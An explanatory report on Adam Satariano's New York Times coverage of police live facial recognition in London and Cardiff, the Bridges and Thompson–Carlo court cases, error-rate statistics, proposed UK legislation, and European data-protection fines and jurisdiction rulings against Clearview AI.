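# Adam Satariano's reporting on facial recognition, police use and Clearview AI in Europe

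## Satariano's articles and how facial recognition works

Adam Satariano is a technology correspondent for The New York Times. His author page at Lawfare, an American law and security publication, lists his focus as digital policy, and the journalist database Prowly places him in the newspaper's London bureau. The Benton Institute's collection of his work also includes articles on a German antitrust ruling against Facebook, Huawei's role in Britain's 5G network and undersea internet cables.

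Facial recognition software turns faces into numbers and compares them. A phone uses it to check its owner's face against one stored face, while the police use it to search for a match among many. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera, within seconds, with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for a match to a stored image of an unknown person after the event. British police forces have scanned crowds since the late 2010s, and campaigners have challenged them in court. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of faces copied from the internet. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts several uses of facial recognition.

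### The articles

Satariano wrote or co-wrote eight articles between 2019 and 2025 that bear on these disputes.

- 4 September 2019: a report on the High Court ruling that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition lawfully.
- 15 September 2019: *Real-Time Surveillance Will Test the British Tolerance for Cameras*, on the Cardiff deployments and the wider British argument about them.
- 24 January 2020: *London Police Are Taking Surveillance to a Whole New Level*, on the Metropolitan Police's decision to move from trials to regular use.
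- April 2021: a report on the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- 14 June 2023: a report on the European Parliament's vote on its version of the act.
- 28 June 2023: *Barred From Grocery Stores by Facial Recognition*, written with his colleague Kashmir Hill, on British shops that share watchlists of suspected shoplifters.
- December 2023: a report on the deal between EU negotiators that settled the act's main terms.
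- 17 September 2025: *Has Britain Gone Too Far With Its Digital Controls?*, which sets facial recognition beside online safety law, encryption and the use of AI in asylum cases. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald carried a syndicated copy.

The strongest judgments in these news reports usually come from the people quoted. In the January 2020 article, Daragh Murray, an academic at the University of Essex, called an earlier London trial "incredibly inaccurate". Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, called the rollout a "breathtaking assault on our rights". Nick Ephgrave, an assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, said the technology improved the old tactic of briefing officers each day on suspects to look out for.

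### From camera to stop

Before a deployment, officers assemble the watchlist, and the software computes a face template for each image on it. A template is a string of numbers that describes a face so it can be compared with others. Developers train the software to produce similar templates for two pictures of the same person, even when the light, angle or expression differs.

The police then set up cameras in a public place. In London they often mount them on a van. As people walk by, the software finds each face in the video, computes its template and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that if no score reaches a threshold the police set in advance, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's biometric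 data and blurs the face on the officers' screens. If a score does reach it, the system raises an alert and shows officers the two images side by side.

The pre-set level is called the threshold. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of every deployment, lists a threshold of 0.64 in every entry to early September. That number is a point on the software's own scale of similarity, not a 64% chance that the two pictures show the same person. A passer-by who scores 0.66 against a wanted man sets off an alert. One who scores 0.62 does not, even if he is the wanted man and a hat or a bad angle has lowered his score. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false alerts, which match a passer-by to the wrong person on the watchlist, but it also means the police miss more of the people they want. Lowering it does the reverse. The choice is a matter of policy as much as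 engineering, since someone has to decide how many wrongful stops are acceptable to avoid missing a suspect.

The risk of false alerts also depends on the size of the watchlist, because each added face is one more person a passer-by might resemble. The London lists in 2026 mostly held between 17,000 and 19,000 faces, up from the roughly 16,000 that Satariano's September 2025 article gave. On 9 January 2026, the cameras in North End, Croydon, scanned an estimated 7,720 faces against a watchlist of 17,909, which makes about 138 million comparisons in two and a half hours. The software has to be extremely reliable on each comparison to keep false alerts down to a handful.

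A person checks each alert before police act on it. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that in the British trials, officers in a control centre watched the feed and, if they agreed with the software, radioed colleagues on the street to pick the person up. The Welsh system worked similarly. JURIST's *UK court allows police use of facial recognition technology* (2019) quotes the judgment's description of an operator reviewing both images before anyone acts.

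How well that review works depends on the officers and on how similar the two faces are. In February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the software matched him with his brother. Holgate and Farbey write that officers doubted Thompson was the man on the list but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

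A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest either. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the Metropolitan Police logged 15 alerts, all of them true, and 12 ended with no action. The force does not publish reasons for individual outcomes. Watchlists can include missing people as well as suspects, and officers who have confirmed an identity still have to decide whether to act. Reporters often see only the last step. The September 2025 article opens with officers near Oxford Street stopping a man with a stroller, questioning him for several minutes and leading him away in handcuffs. The police would not specify why.

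### Searching stored images

A retrospective search starts instead with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps a still from a shop's CCTV, whom an investigator wants to identify. The software computes a template from the picture, compares it with the templates in a database and typically returns a ranked list of the closest faces, which a person then has to check. The investigator doesn't have to decide on the spot, so there is time to look for other evidence.

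In a January 2020 article, Satariano explained what was new about London's facial recognition system by contrasting it with American police practice. Many American departments, including New York's, compared photographs with a database of mug shots. The London system used real-time scanning, which was rarer and could pick people out as soon as a camera filmed them.

Live and retrospective facial recognition expose different people. Live recognition takes a template from everyone who walks past, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police, and compares it with a fairly short list. A retrospective search takes a template from one unknown face and compares it with everyone in a database. If the database holds custody photographs, the people exposed have at least been in custody. Clearview AI built its database by untargeted scraping, the automated mass copying of face images from the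 internet, so a search can turn up anyone whose picture was ever online. The New York Times found that more than 600 law enforcement agencies were using Clearview by January 2020.

Errors also look different, because a ranked list nearly always has somebody at the top, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. The larger the database, the more convincing the best wrong candidate is likely to be.

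Some tools fall between the two. Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, said in September 2025 that officers would get facial recognition on their phones to confirm suspects' identities on the street. An officer would choose one face and search for it while the person was still there.

### Two ways of counting errors

In September 2019 Satariano reported figures from an air show in Wales where the police had used live facial recognition. The system scanned over 21,000 faces and produced seven matches, four of which were wrong.

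The four false alerts at the air show give two error rates, both correct. Dividing them by the 21,000 faces scanned gives about 0.02%, or roughly one in 5,000, which is the chance that a passer-by will set off a false alert. Dividing them by the seven alerts gives 57%, which is the chance that an alert points at the wrong person. The second rate is about 3,000 times the first because the system scanned about 3,000 faces for each alert.

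The gap is wide because wanted people are rare in a crowd. If the software had made the same four mistakes among the same 21,000 visitors but had correctly recognised 36 people on the watchlist, the rate per face would still be 0.02%, while the share of alerts that were wrong would drop from 57% to 10%. If nobody on the watchlist had come, that share would be 100%. The rate per face therefore depends mostly on the software, the threshold and the watchlist, while the rate per alert also depends on who is in the crowd.

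Something close to that last case happened in a trial by British Transport Police, which polices the railways. The trial cost more than £320,000, scanned half a million faces and raised a single alert, which was false, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews in *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face scanned was slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's, but the share of alerts that were false was 100 percent.

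The London force's annual review, which covers the year to September 2025, allows the same two calculations on a much larger scale. The Register's *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* gives the false alerts as 0.0003% of 3,147,436 faces and as 0.48% of 2,077 alerts, which is ten either way. The table lists these cases alongside two single days from the London log.

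| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh air show, reported 2019 | over 21,000 | 7 | 4 | 0.02% | 57% |
| British Transport Police trial | about 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Croydon, 9 January 2026 | 7,720 | 9 | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |
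| Cricklewood, 3 August 2026 | 3,500 | 6 | 1 | 0.03% | 17% |

The two columns on the right rank the deployments differently. Cricklewood had a higher error rate per face than the air show but a much lower one per alert. A single day also provides too little data to make either rate reliable. Cricklewood had only one mistake, without which both its rates would have been zero, and the air show's 57% is based on seven alerts.

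Police forces tend to quote the first rate. In the log, the column headed "False Alert Rate" counts false alerts per face seen, so Croydon's entry for 9 January reads 0.01%. A reader who took the heading to mean a share of alerts would conclude that one alert in 10,000 was wrong, when it was one in nine. After the High Court found for the force in April 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, none of which led to an arrest. (The difference between ten and 12 is probably one of dates, since the annual review ran from September to September.)

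Critics tend to quote the second rate, the share of alerts that are false. The best-known figure against the early London trials, that only eight of 42 identifications were correct, is calculated per alert. But SW Londoner reports, using the force's deployment records, that the false share of alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The police could now claim a large improvement by quoting either rate from the past two years in London.

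Some figures fit neither method. In the September 2025 article, a police spokesperson said the technology had misidentified only one person in 2024 "out of more than 33,000 cases". The article does not define "cases". Compared with the following year's totals, 33,000 looks far too high to be a count of alerts and far too low to be a count of faces, so the claim is hard to interpret.

The rate per alert also has a weakness, because it depends on how officers classify doubtful alerts. The London log has a column for true alerts that remain unconfirmed. At Tottenham Court Road on 23 April 2026, officers confirmed 12 of 14 alerts as true and counted the other two as true without confirmation, so the official number of false alerts that day is zero. If both unconfirmed alerts were mistakes, 14% of the alerts were false.

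Neither rate shows who the mistakes affect. Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual review involved Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to determine whether the software itself is biased, and a proper test would also require data on who walked past the cameras and who was on the watchlist.

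Neither rate counts the times a wanted person walks past the cameras without triggering an alert. The London log doesn't record these misses, and a street deployment could hardly do so, because nobody knows who the software missed. Measuring them requires a controlled test in which volunteers whose faces are on the list walk past the cameras and someone counts how many the system recognises. Without such a test, the single alert in the railway trial could mean that almost nobody on the list passed the cameras, or that they did and the software failed to recognise them.

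## Live facial recognition by police in London and Cardiff, and the court challenges

### From Cardiff to Oxford Street

South Wales Police began piloting live facial recognition in mid-2017. Satariano's September 2019 article from Cardiff opens with officers getting out of a camera van before a Wales–Ireland rugby match and arresting a man whose face the software had matched. In January 2020, Satariano reported in The New York Times that, according to the force, the system had helped it arrest 58 wanted people by September 2019. Officers were then using it in the city every few weeks, often at big events such as rugby matches or a concert by the metal band Slipknot. But most of its alerts at a Welsh air show had been wrong, and Tony Porter, Britain's surveillance camera commissioner, wanted police to stop using live systems until there had been a fuller review.

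The Metropolitan Police announced that same January that it would start using live facial recognition regularly, two months after a fatal stabbing attack at London Bridge. The force said the cameras would help it tackle serious violence and child sexual exploitation, and promised to put up signs and hand out leaflets wherever it used them. Daragh Murray, the Essex academic who had called the London trial inaccurate, also objected to the lack of rules, telling the newspaper that the police had too much leeway and that it was unclear how they decided whom to put on a watchlist. Seven months later the Court of Appeal made much the same criticism of the Welsh force.

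By September 2025, when Satariano watched officers near Oxford Street lead away the man with the stroller, the debate had shifted from whether the technology worked to how widely the police should use it. The police said they had arrested seven people at that deployment, some wanted for robbery or assault. More than 1,000 people in London had been charged or cited with the technology's help since January 2024, according to police figures in the Deccan Herald copy of the article. Gavin Stephens, chair of the National Police Chiefs' Council, pointed to 61 arrests at the Notting Hill Carnival and asked why the police wouldn't use such a tool to find people wanted for serious offences. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch said Britain had gone much further than other democracies and there had to be limits.

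### The Essex review and the later figures

The Metropolitan Police ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019 and invited Murray and a colleague at Essex, Peter Fussey, to report independently on the last six. As they describe in *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray observed each deployment from beginning to end, sat in on briefings and debriefings, interviewed the people involved and read many of the force's internal documents. They studied how officers used the system as well as how often the software was right.

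Fussey and Murray's 2019 review could confirm only eight of the software's 42 matches as correct. Officers rejected 16 matches as not credible and lost another four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22 people and found that 14, nearly two-thirds, were not the person on the watchlist, even though an officer had looked at both pictures first. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to act on the software's alerts, which weakens the human check.

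Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, responded that the force was disappointed by the review's negative and unbalanced tone. The force published its own evaluation with the National Physical Laboratory in February 2020. This evaluation led to press reports that the technology was "70% effective", a figure from a controlled test with volunteers. Fussey and Murray object that supporters confused this result with performance on real crowds.

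Both findings can be true. Suppose ten wanted people pass a camera among thousands of others, and the software picks out seven of them but also raises 30 false alerts. It has found 70% of the wanted people, but 30 of its 37 alerts, or 81%, are wrong.

The force's later figures are far better, with only ten false alerts in about 2,000 matches in the year to September 2025. The 2019 figures are not exactly comparable, because the Essex academics counted a match as correct only if a stop had confirmed it, whereas the force counts an alert as false only if officers decide that it was. But this difference could hardly explain the improvement from 14 confirmed mistakes in 42 matches. The quality of the watchlist images probably helps. The force now builds its lists mainly from custody photographs because CCTV stills are not accurate enough, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition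 tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

Whether the remaining mistakes fall unfairly on Black people is still in dispute. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The force denies that this is statistically significant, but that depends on who walked past the cameras. At the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. If the crowds had matched that share and everyone had faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten being for Black people would be about four in a million. If half the passers-by were Black, it would be about one in 18. Police choose where to put their cameras, so the city-wide share may be a poor guide to the crowds. The watchlist matters too, because the more Black faces it contains, the more people Black passers-by could be mistaken for.

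The arrest figures vary just as much with place and method. By May 2026 the force credited the technology with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024. In Croydon, south London, it fixed cameras to lampposts for six months from October 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the results as 173 arrests from over 470,000 people passing, or one for every 2,700. Essex Police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, one for every 19,000, according to figures from The Guardian in Statewatch's *England* (2026). The British Transport Police trial led directly to no arrests at all, as Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported. (Statewatch also gives 44 arrests for London in the first four months of 2026. That seems too low, since Reuters reported six from two deployments on a single day in May.)

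Arrests alone do not show that the cameras reduce crime. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the Croydon area during the pilot, compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. Without figures for similar places that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much crime would have fallen anyway.

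### Bridges v South Wales Police

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, brought the first court case. He believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, on 21 December 2017 while he was Christmas shopping and on 27 March 2018 at a peaceful protest outside an arms fair. He was not on any watchlist. He argued that the scans breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, data protection law, and the duty of public bodies to consider equality.

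The High Court ruled against Bridges on 4 September 2019, in the judgment that Satariano covered. But the judges accepted that scanning a face interferes with the right to private life, even if the software deletes the template almost at once. The Human Rights Law Centre's *UK High Court upholds police use of automated facial recognition technology* explains their reasoning that a person in a public place can expect to be photographed, but extracting unique biometric data from the image goes further.

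An interference with Article 8 can still be lawful if it has a basis in law and is proportionate. The judges found that basis in the police's general common-law power to prevent and detect crime, together with existing data protection law, codes of practice and the force's own policies. On proportionality, they noted that the police had used the cameras openly, for short periods and to look for particular people. They dismissed the equality claim because they saw no firm evidence that the software produced discriminatory results.

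Fussey and Murray thought the court's reasoning was inconsistent. The judges had treated live facial recognition as no more intrusive than ordinary street CCTV when deciding how much legal authority it needed, but had also found that it engaged the privacy rights of everyone it scanned.

Bridges appealed, and on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed three of his five grounds.

| Ground | High Court, 2019 | Court of Appeal, 2020 |
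|---|---|---|
| The scans had no adequate basis in law | Rejected | Succeeded |
| The scans were disproportionate | Rejected | Failed |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Rejected | Succeeded |
| The force lacked a proper policy document for sensitive data | Left open | Failed |
| The force breached its equality duty | Rejected | Succeeded |

The first ground succeeded because the force's rules largely left individual officers to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The watchlist could include anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, a category with no clear boundary. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a law firm's commentary on the later London case, describes the test the court applied, under which the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be.

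Bridges also won on data protection and equality grounds. Data protection law required the force to assess the risks to people's rights before using the system, but it based its assessment on the mistaken assumption that the scans did not infringe Article 8. On equality, the appeal judges, unlike the High Court, considered whether the force had met its duty to make reasonable enquiries about bias in the software. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The force had never made those enquiries, partly because the manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential.

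Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges said that the effect on him was negligible and did not become weightier because many others had experienced the same thing. The ground about the policy document failed because the law requiring one came into force after both scans.

The ruling left police forces a way to keep using live facial recognition, because the court had objected to gaps in the rules and the paperwork, which forces could try to fill.

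### Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police

The Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch challenged it in court. Officers had stopped Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him with his brother. Two of the claimants' barristers had also acted for Bridges, according to Big Brother Watch. The claim concerned only the new policy, which came after the stop, so the judges did not have to decide whether the stop was lawful. Thompson brought a separate claim for damages.

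The two claimants argued that the policy still left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom they used the cameras, the same point on which Bridges had won. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate. Carlo also invoked the rights to free expression and assembly, arguing that scanning at protests could discourage people from attending.

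Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) sets out the three situations in which the policy permits a deployment:

- at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be;
- in protective security operations, such as those for major events;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular location.

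Most of the argument was about hotspots. According to the legal blog Inforrm, the force lays a grid of hexagons over London, scores each one on three years of crime data, and treats those in the top 25% of a local command's territory as hotspots. For deployments in these places, the watchlist can include only people in five categories tied to particular offences or court orders.

The claimants said this covered large parts of London. A relative measure does have that effect, because about a quarter of the hexagons in every command will qualify however low crime falls. For the judges, however, a broad power was not necessarily arbitrary. They asked whether clear rules governed its use, and decided that the rules on locations and watchlists, combined with approval by senior officers, were enough. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of the city the policy reached because the reports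 did not help answer that question.

The policy also lets the force use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The claimants thought this too subjective, but the judges read the phrase as meaning the organisation's accumulated evidence rather than one officer's hunch. They were not persuaded that the technology had become much more intrusive since Bridges. Officers must also consider the risk of deterring lawful protest before each deployment, which the judges thought was a real safeguard.

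Because the claim was narrow, the court did not decide whether scanning crowds is necessary or whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the equality duty, which had helped Bridges to win. CMS nevertheless reads the judgment as suggesting that a discrimination claim with proper evidence might succeed. The judges accepted that the force might have used the same watchlist in two places, but the claimants had not properly pleaded that complaint. The judges also declined to speculate about how the policy would apply to permanent cameras.

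### Appeal, expansion and promised legislation

Thompson and Carlo want to challenge the ruling, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for an appeal. No appeal ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

The police have meanwhile begun using the technology in situations that the judgment did not settle. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in central London. The force told Reuters that it had intelligence about a possible threat to public safety and had put the cameras on the approaches to the march, not along the route. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said Britain risked becoming "a nation of suspects".

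In June the force announced plans for lamppost cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest from October, describes permanent cameras planned for Oxford Street in December. The High Court found the Cardiff scans proportionate in 2019 partly because each deployment was short, and that reason is weaker if the force leaves cameras in place instead of bringing them in for a few hours.

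Officers are also starting to carry the technology on phones, and rules about where to park a van do little to control that use. Mark Rowley promised phone-based checks in September 2025. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 officers were trialling them by 20 November 2026, and objects that officers can scan people without their consent.

According to Statewatch, at least a dozen police forces in England and Wales outside London have used live facial recognition. The Home Office said in January 2026 that it would pay for 40 more vans, bringing the total to 50.

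No act of Parliament deals specifically with police use of facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and published its response on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes a law that would cover the police and other public bodies and create a single independent regulator. The regulator could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Ministers also promise independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and legal codes of practice for police and private businesses, including shops.

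How much this would restrict the police depends on wording the government has yet to publish. The Home Office says forces would use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". With 17,000 faces on a watchlist, officers could believe that about almost any busy street in London. Requiring specific intelligence about a named person would rule out many current deployments.

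William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan, but in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked for more detail on how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator will have enough money and staff. Rowley, by contrast, warned against "clumsy regulations" after the April judgment, as Clarke reported for the radio station LBC.

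The government intends to put the new rules in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster wrote on 17 November. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced that MPs would examine whether new police technologies, including live facial recognition, deliver the benefits that forces expect.

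## European fines and orders against Clearview AI

Kashmir Hill exposed Clearview AI in The New York Times on 18 January 2020. Her investigation, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, described an app that searched more than three billion images. Adam Satariano, her colleague and later co-author, mentioned the company briefly in January 2020 and June 2023, but does not seem to have written about any of the European fines.

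Hill's reporting prompted lawsuits in the United States and then complaints in Europe. Fortune (2021) noted that private individuals, as well as the police, had used the app to spy on people. On 27 May 2021 four groups filed complaints in five countries: Privacy International in Britain and France, the Hermes Centre in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. Within two years all five countries' data protection authorities had ruled against Clearview, and the Dutch authority followed in 2024. The company denies that European law applies to it.

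### How Clearview builds and searches its database

The most detailed public account of Clearview's method is the First-tier Tribunal's decision in a British case, *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), in which the company's general counsel gave evidence. It describes programs called scrapers that visit websites and copy the pictures they find, along with the page address, any caption and, for pictures from social media, the name and description on the profile. The scrapers don't get past passwords or privacy settings, but some of those run by outside contractors ignore the files that site owners use to ask scrapers to stay away.

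Clearview's software discards pictures without faces and computes a template for each face in the others. It stores similar templates close together, which speeds up searching. According to the tribunal, the database held over 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The Czech journalist Vlačihová gives a more recent figure of 60 billion faces in *60 miliard tváří*.

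To search Clearview's database, an investigator uploads a picture of someone, and the system returns up to 120 similar pictures, closest first. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. If no stored face is similar enough, the system returns nothing, whereas many retrospective searches always list the nearest candidates. Clearview tells clients in its terms to confirm an identity by other means. Its software scored above 99% in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but that score is a poor guide to its accuracy when searching a database this large.

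Each result also links to the page where the scraper found the picture, so a Clearview match can lead to someone's family, friends and job, whereas a match in a custody database leads to a police record. In the examples the tribunal saw, investigators could work out whether a person had a partner or children, smoked, drove a car or had been arrested. They could have found much of this with an ordinary search engine, but more slowly, and only if they knew what to search for.

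### What the authorities decided

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of the legal grounds on a fixed list to use personal data. Clearview had not asked for anyone's consent. The obvious alternative was "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* summarises the complainants' argument that mass copying of faces could not meet that test. The authorities agreed that Clearview had no legal ground.

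The law protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data, but one exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Although Clearview copies only pictures that anyone can see, the complainants argued that the exception did not apply. A wedding guest may appear in a picture that somebody else posted, and even people who post their own portraits have not published a face template.

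Clearview also failed to tell people that it had their data or to deal properly with their requests. The British regulator, the ICO, found breaches of the rights to see, correct and delete personal data and to object to its use. *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*, from SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, adds that Clearview had no process to stop it keeping data indefinitely. When people asked whether they were in the database, Clearview requested more information, including photographs, which may have put them off. Journalists at the Greek newsroom Solomon later asked what data Clearview held on one of their reporters and got no answer.

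| Authority | Date | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022, announced in March | €20m | Delete data and stop collecting it |
| Britain | May 2022 | £7.5m | Delete UK residents' data and stop using it |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it |
| France | October 2022 | €20m | Comply with an order of December 2021 to delete data and stop using it |
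| France | May 2023 | €5.2m | Further penalty for ignoring the 2021 order |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete data, but no general ban |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5m | Delete data and stop collecting it |

The French authority gave Clearview two months to obey an order and imposed the two fines when the company did not. The ICO proposed a fine of just over £17 million in November 2021 but later imposed less than half that amount.

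Clearview says it cannot carry out orders like these. Hoan Ton-That, its co-founder and former chief executive, argued that the company cannot delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person has French citizenship. But the GDPR protects people who are in the EU, whatever their citizenship, and Clearview has filtered pictures by location. After a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, it blocked searches of photos whose data placed them in the state. It also stopped making templates from pictures on sites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their web addresses.

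A European version of that filter would still miss most of the pictures. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, because websites usually strip it when people upload a photo. Clearview could block those images and pictures from recognisably European sites, but a Parisian's photo on an American social network would probably stay in the database. To be sure of complying, the company might have to delete everything. It has argued in Britain that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

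### The British case on jurisdiction

After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. Clearview did not respond to the Greek or French authorities, but it appealed against the British fine, so judges have examined its argument in detail.

The GDPR covers a company with no European office if it offers goods or services to people in Europe, or uses their data in ways related to monitoring their behaviour there. The UK GDPR has the same rule for people in Britain. The ICO relied on the monitoring condition. By the time of the fine, Clearview's customers were police and security agencies, and their contractors, in the United States and countries such as Brazil and Mexico. Clearview replied that it ran a search engine and monitored nobody, and that its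 customers worked for foreign governments, which Britain had no power to regulate.

On 17 October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview, though it rejected much of the company's argument. The judge and two tribunal members thought that a description of someone's behaviour would contain a verb, so a name or hair colour would not count, but smoking or meeting a friend would. In their view, an investigator who used search results to learn about a person's behaviour was monitoring that person, even with a single search. They found that Clearview did not do this itself, because computing and sorting templates was a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about anyone's behaviour. But Clearview built the database so that its customers could monitor people, and the tribunal considered that link close enough to bring the company within the law's territorial reach.

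Clearview won on the scope of the GDPR, which excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law". Both sides accepted that the acts of foreign governments fell outside that scope, and the tribunal decided that Clearview's work for those governments did too. Mulcaire told Biometric Update (2023) that the ruling had vindicated the company's "common-sense position". But if Clearview had sold the same searches to private firms abroad, most of the tribunal's reasoning would have counted against it.

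The ICO appealed on four grounds. On 6 October 2025, a three-judge Upper Tribunal panel allowed the first three in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

The first ground concerned Clearview's customers. The judges accepted Privacy International's argument that the exclusion covers only powers that EU member states have kept for themselves, and does not apply to foreign governments or the firms that serve them. A separate principle of international law protects foreign states from regulation by another state. But some of Clearview's customers were private contractors, and Clearview had not shown that they were exercising state authority.

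On the second ground, the judges found that the lower tribunal had applied its reasoning about Clearview's customers to Clearview itself without explaining why. Clearview was a private business, and the ICO had fined it for its own use of data. Selling to a foreign government did not entitle the company to that government's protection.

On the third ground, the judges made their broadest ruling, that Clearview itself monitors people. They compared it to a CCTV camera, which can monitor a street from the moment someone starts recording, even if nobody ever watches the footage. They reasoned that Clearview was monitoring people because it had collected and organised the data so that someone could later use it to build a profile. They pointed to its file on one man, which showed him over time with the same child, performing a song, holding a large number of dollar bills and carrying a handgun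 tucked into his belt or pocket. Clearview had gathered and sorted all this before any customer searched for him.

This ruling goes well beyond the earlier one because a company can now count as monitoring people without looking at them. Clearview objected that a foreign firm cannot be expected to know what its customers do with search results. The judges pointed to Clearview's training sessions for customers, called "Lunch and Learn", which promoted the service as a tool for following people as well as identifying them. The company also argued that applying the whole GDPR to the few British people who might turn up in its customers' results would be disproportionate. The judges replied that the law has no minimum number, and that proportionality matters when a regulator decides whether to impose a penalty and how large.

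The ICO lost only on the fourth ground, which concerned a trial of Clearview's service in Britain between June 2019 and March 2020. British clients made 721 searches during the trial, and the ICO wanted to use it as another basis for jurisdiction. But its lawyers had not pursued the point before the lower tribunal.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and whether the fine was justified. No British court has yet ruled on either question. On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

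The Court of Appeal listed the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the three issues using the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO. The court has to decide whether Clearview monitors behaviour, whether its work is related to monitoring by its customers, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the UK GDPR. Privacy International says Clearview must lose if the judges find that it monitors behaviour itself. If they find that only the customers do, the exemption for foreign governments matters again. No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

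### Why the fines remain unpaid

Even if the ICO finally wins, Clearview might still not pay. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators Across Europe* (2025), a joint investigation with the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. After the October 2025 ruling, Privacy International wrote in *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that the French, Italian and Greek fines totaled €65.2 million and that, as far as it knew, none had been paid. The Dutch fine brings the EU total to €95.7 million.

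When a company has an office in Europe, the authorities can seize its bank accounts or other property if it refuses to pay. Clearview appears to have neither offices nor assets in the EU, so a European authority would need American help, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect this kind of fine. According to a 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, many countries, including the United States, do not enforce administrative penalties from abroad. They will often enforce a foreign court's judgment in a dispute between private parties, but a regulator's fine is a claim by a foreign state.

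Regulators have had difficulty even delivering their decisions to Clearview. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, and Clearview never did. Greece tried to serve its decision through its consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to collect it, according to a September 2024 document. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. Its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm.

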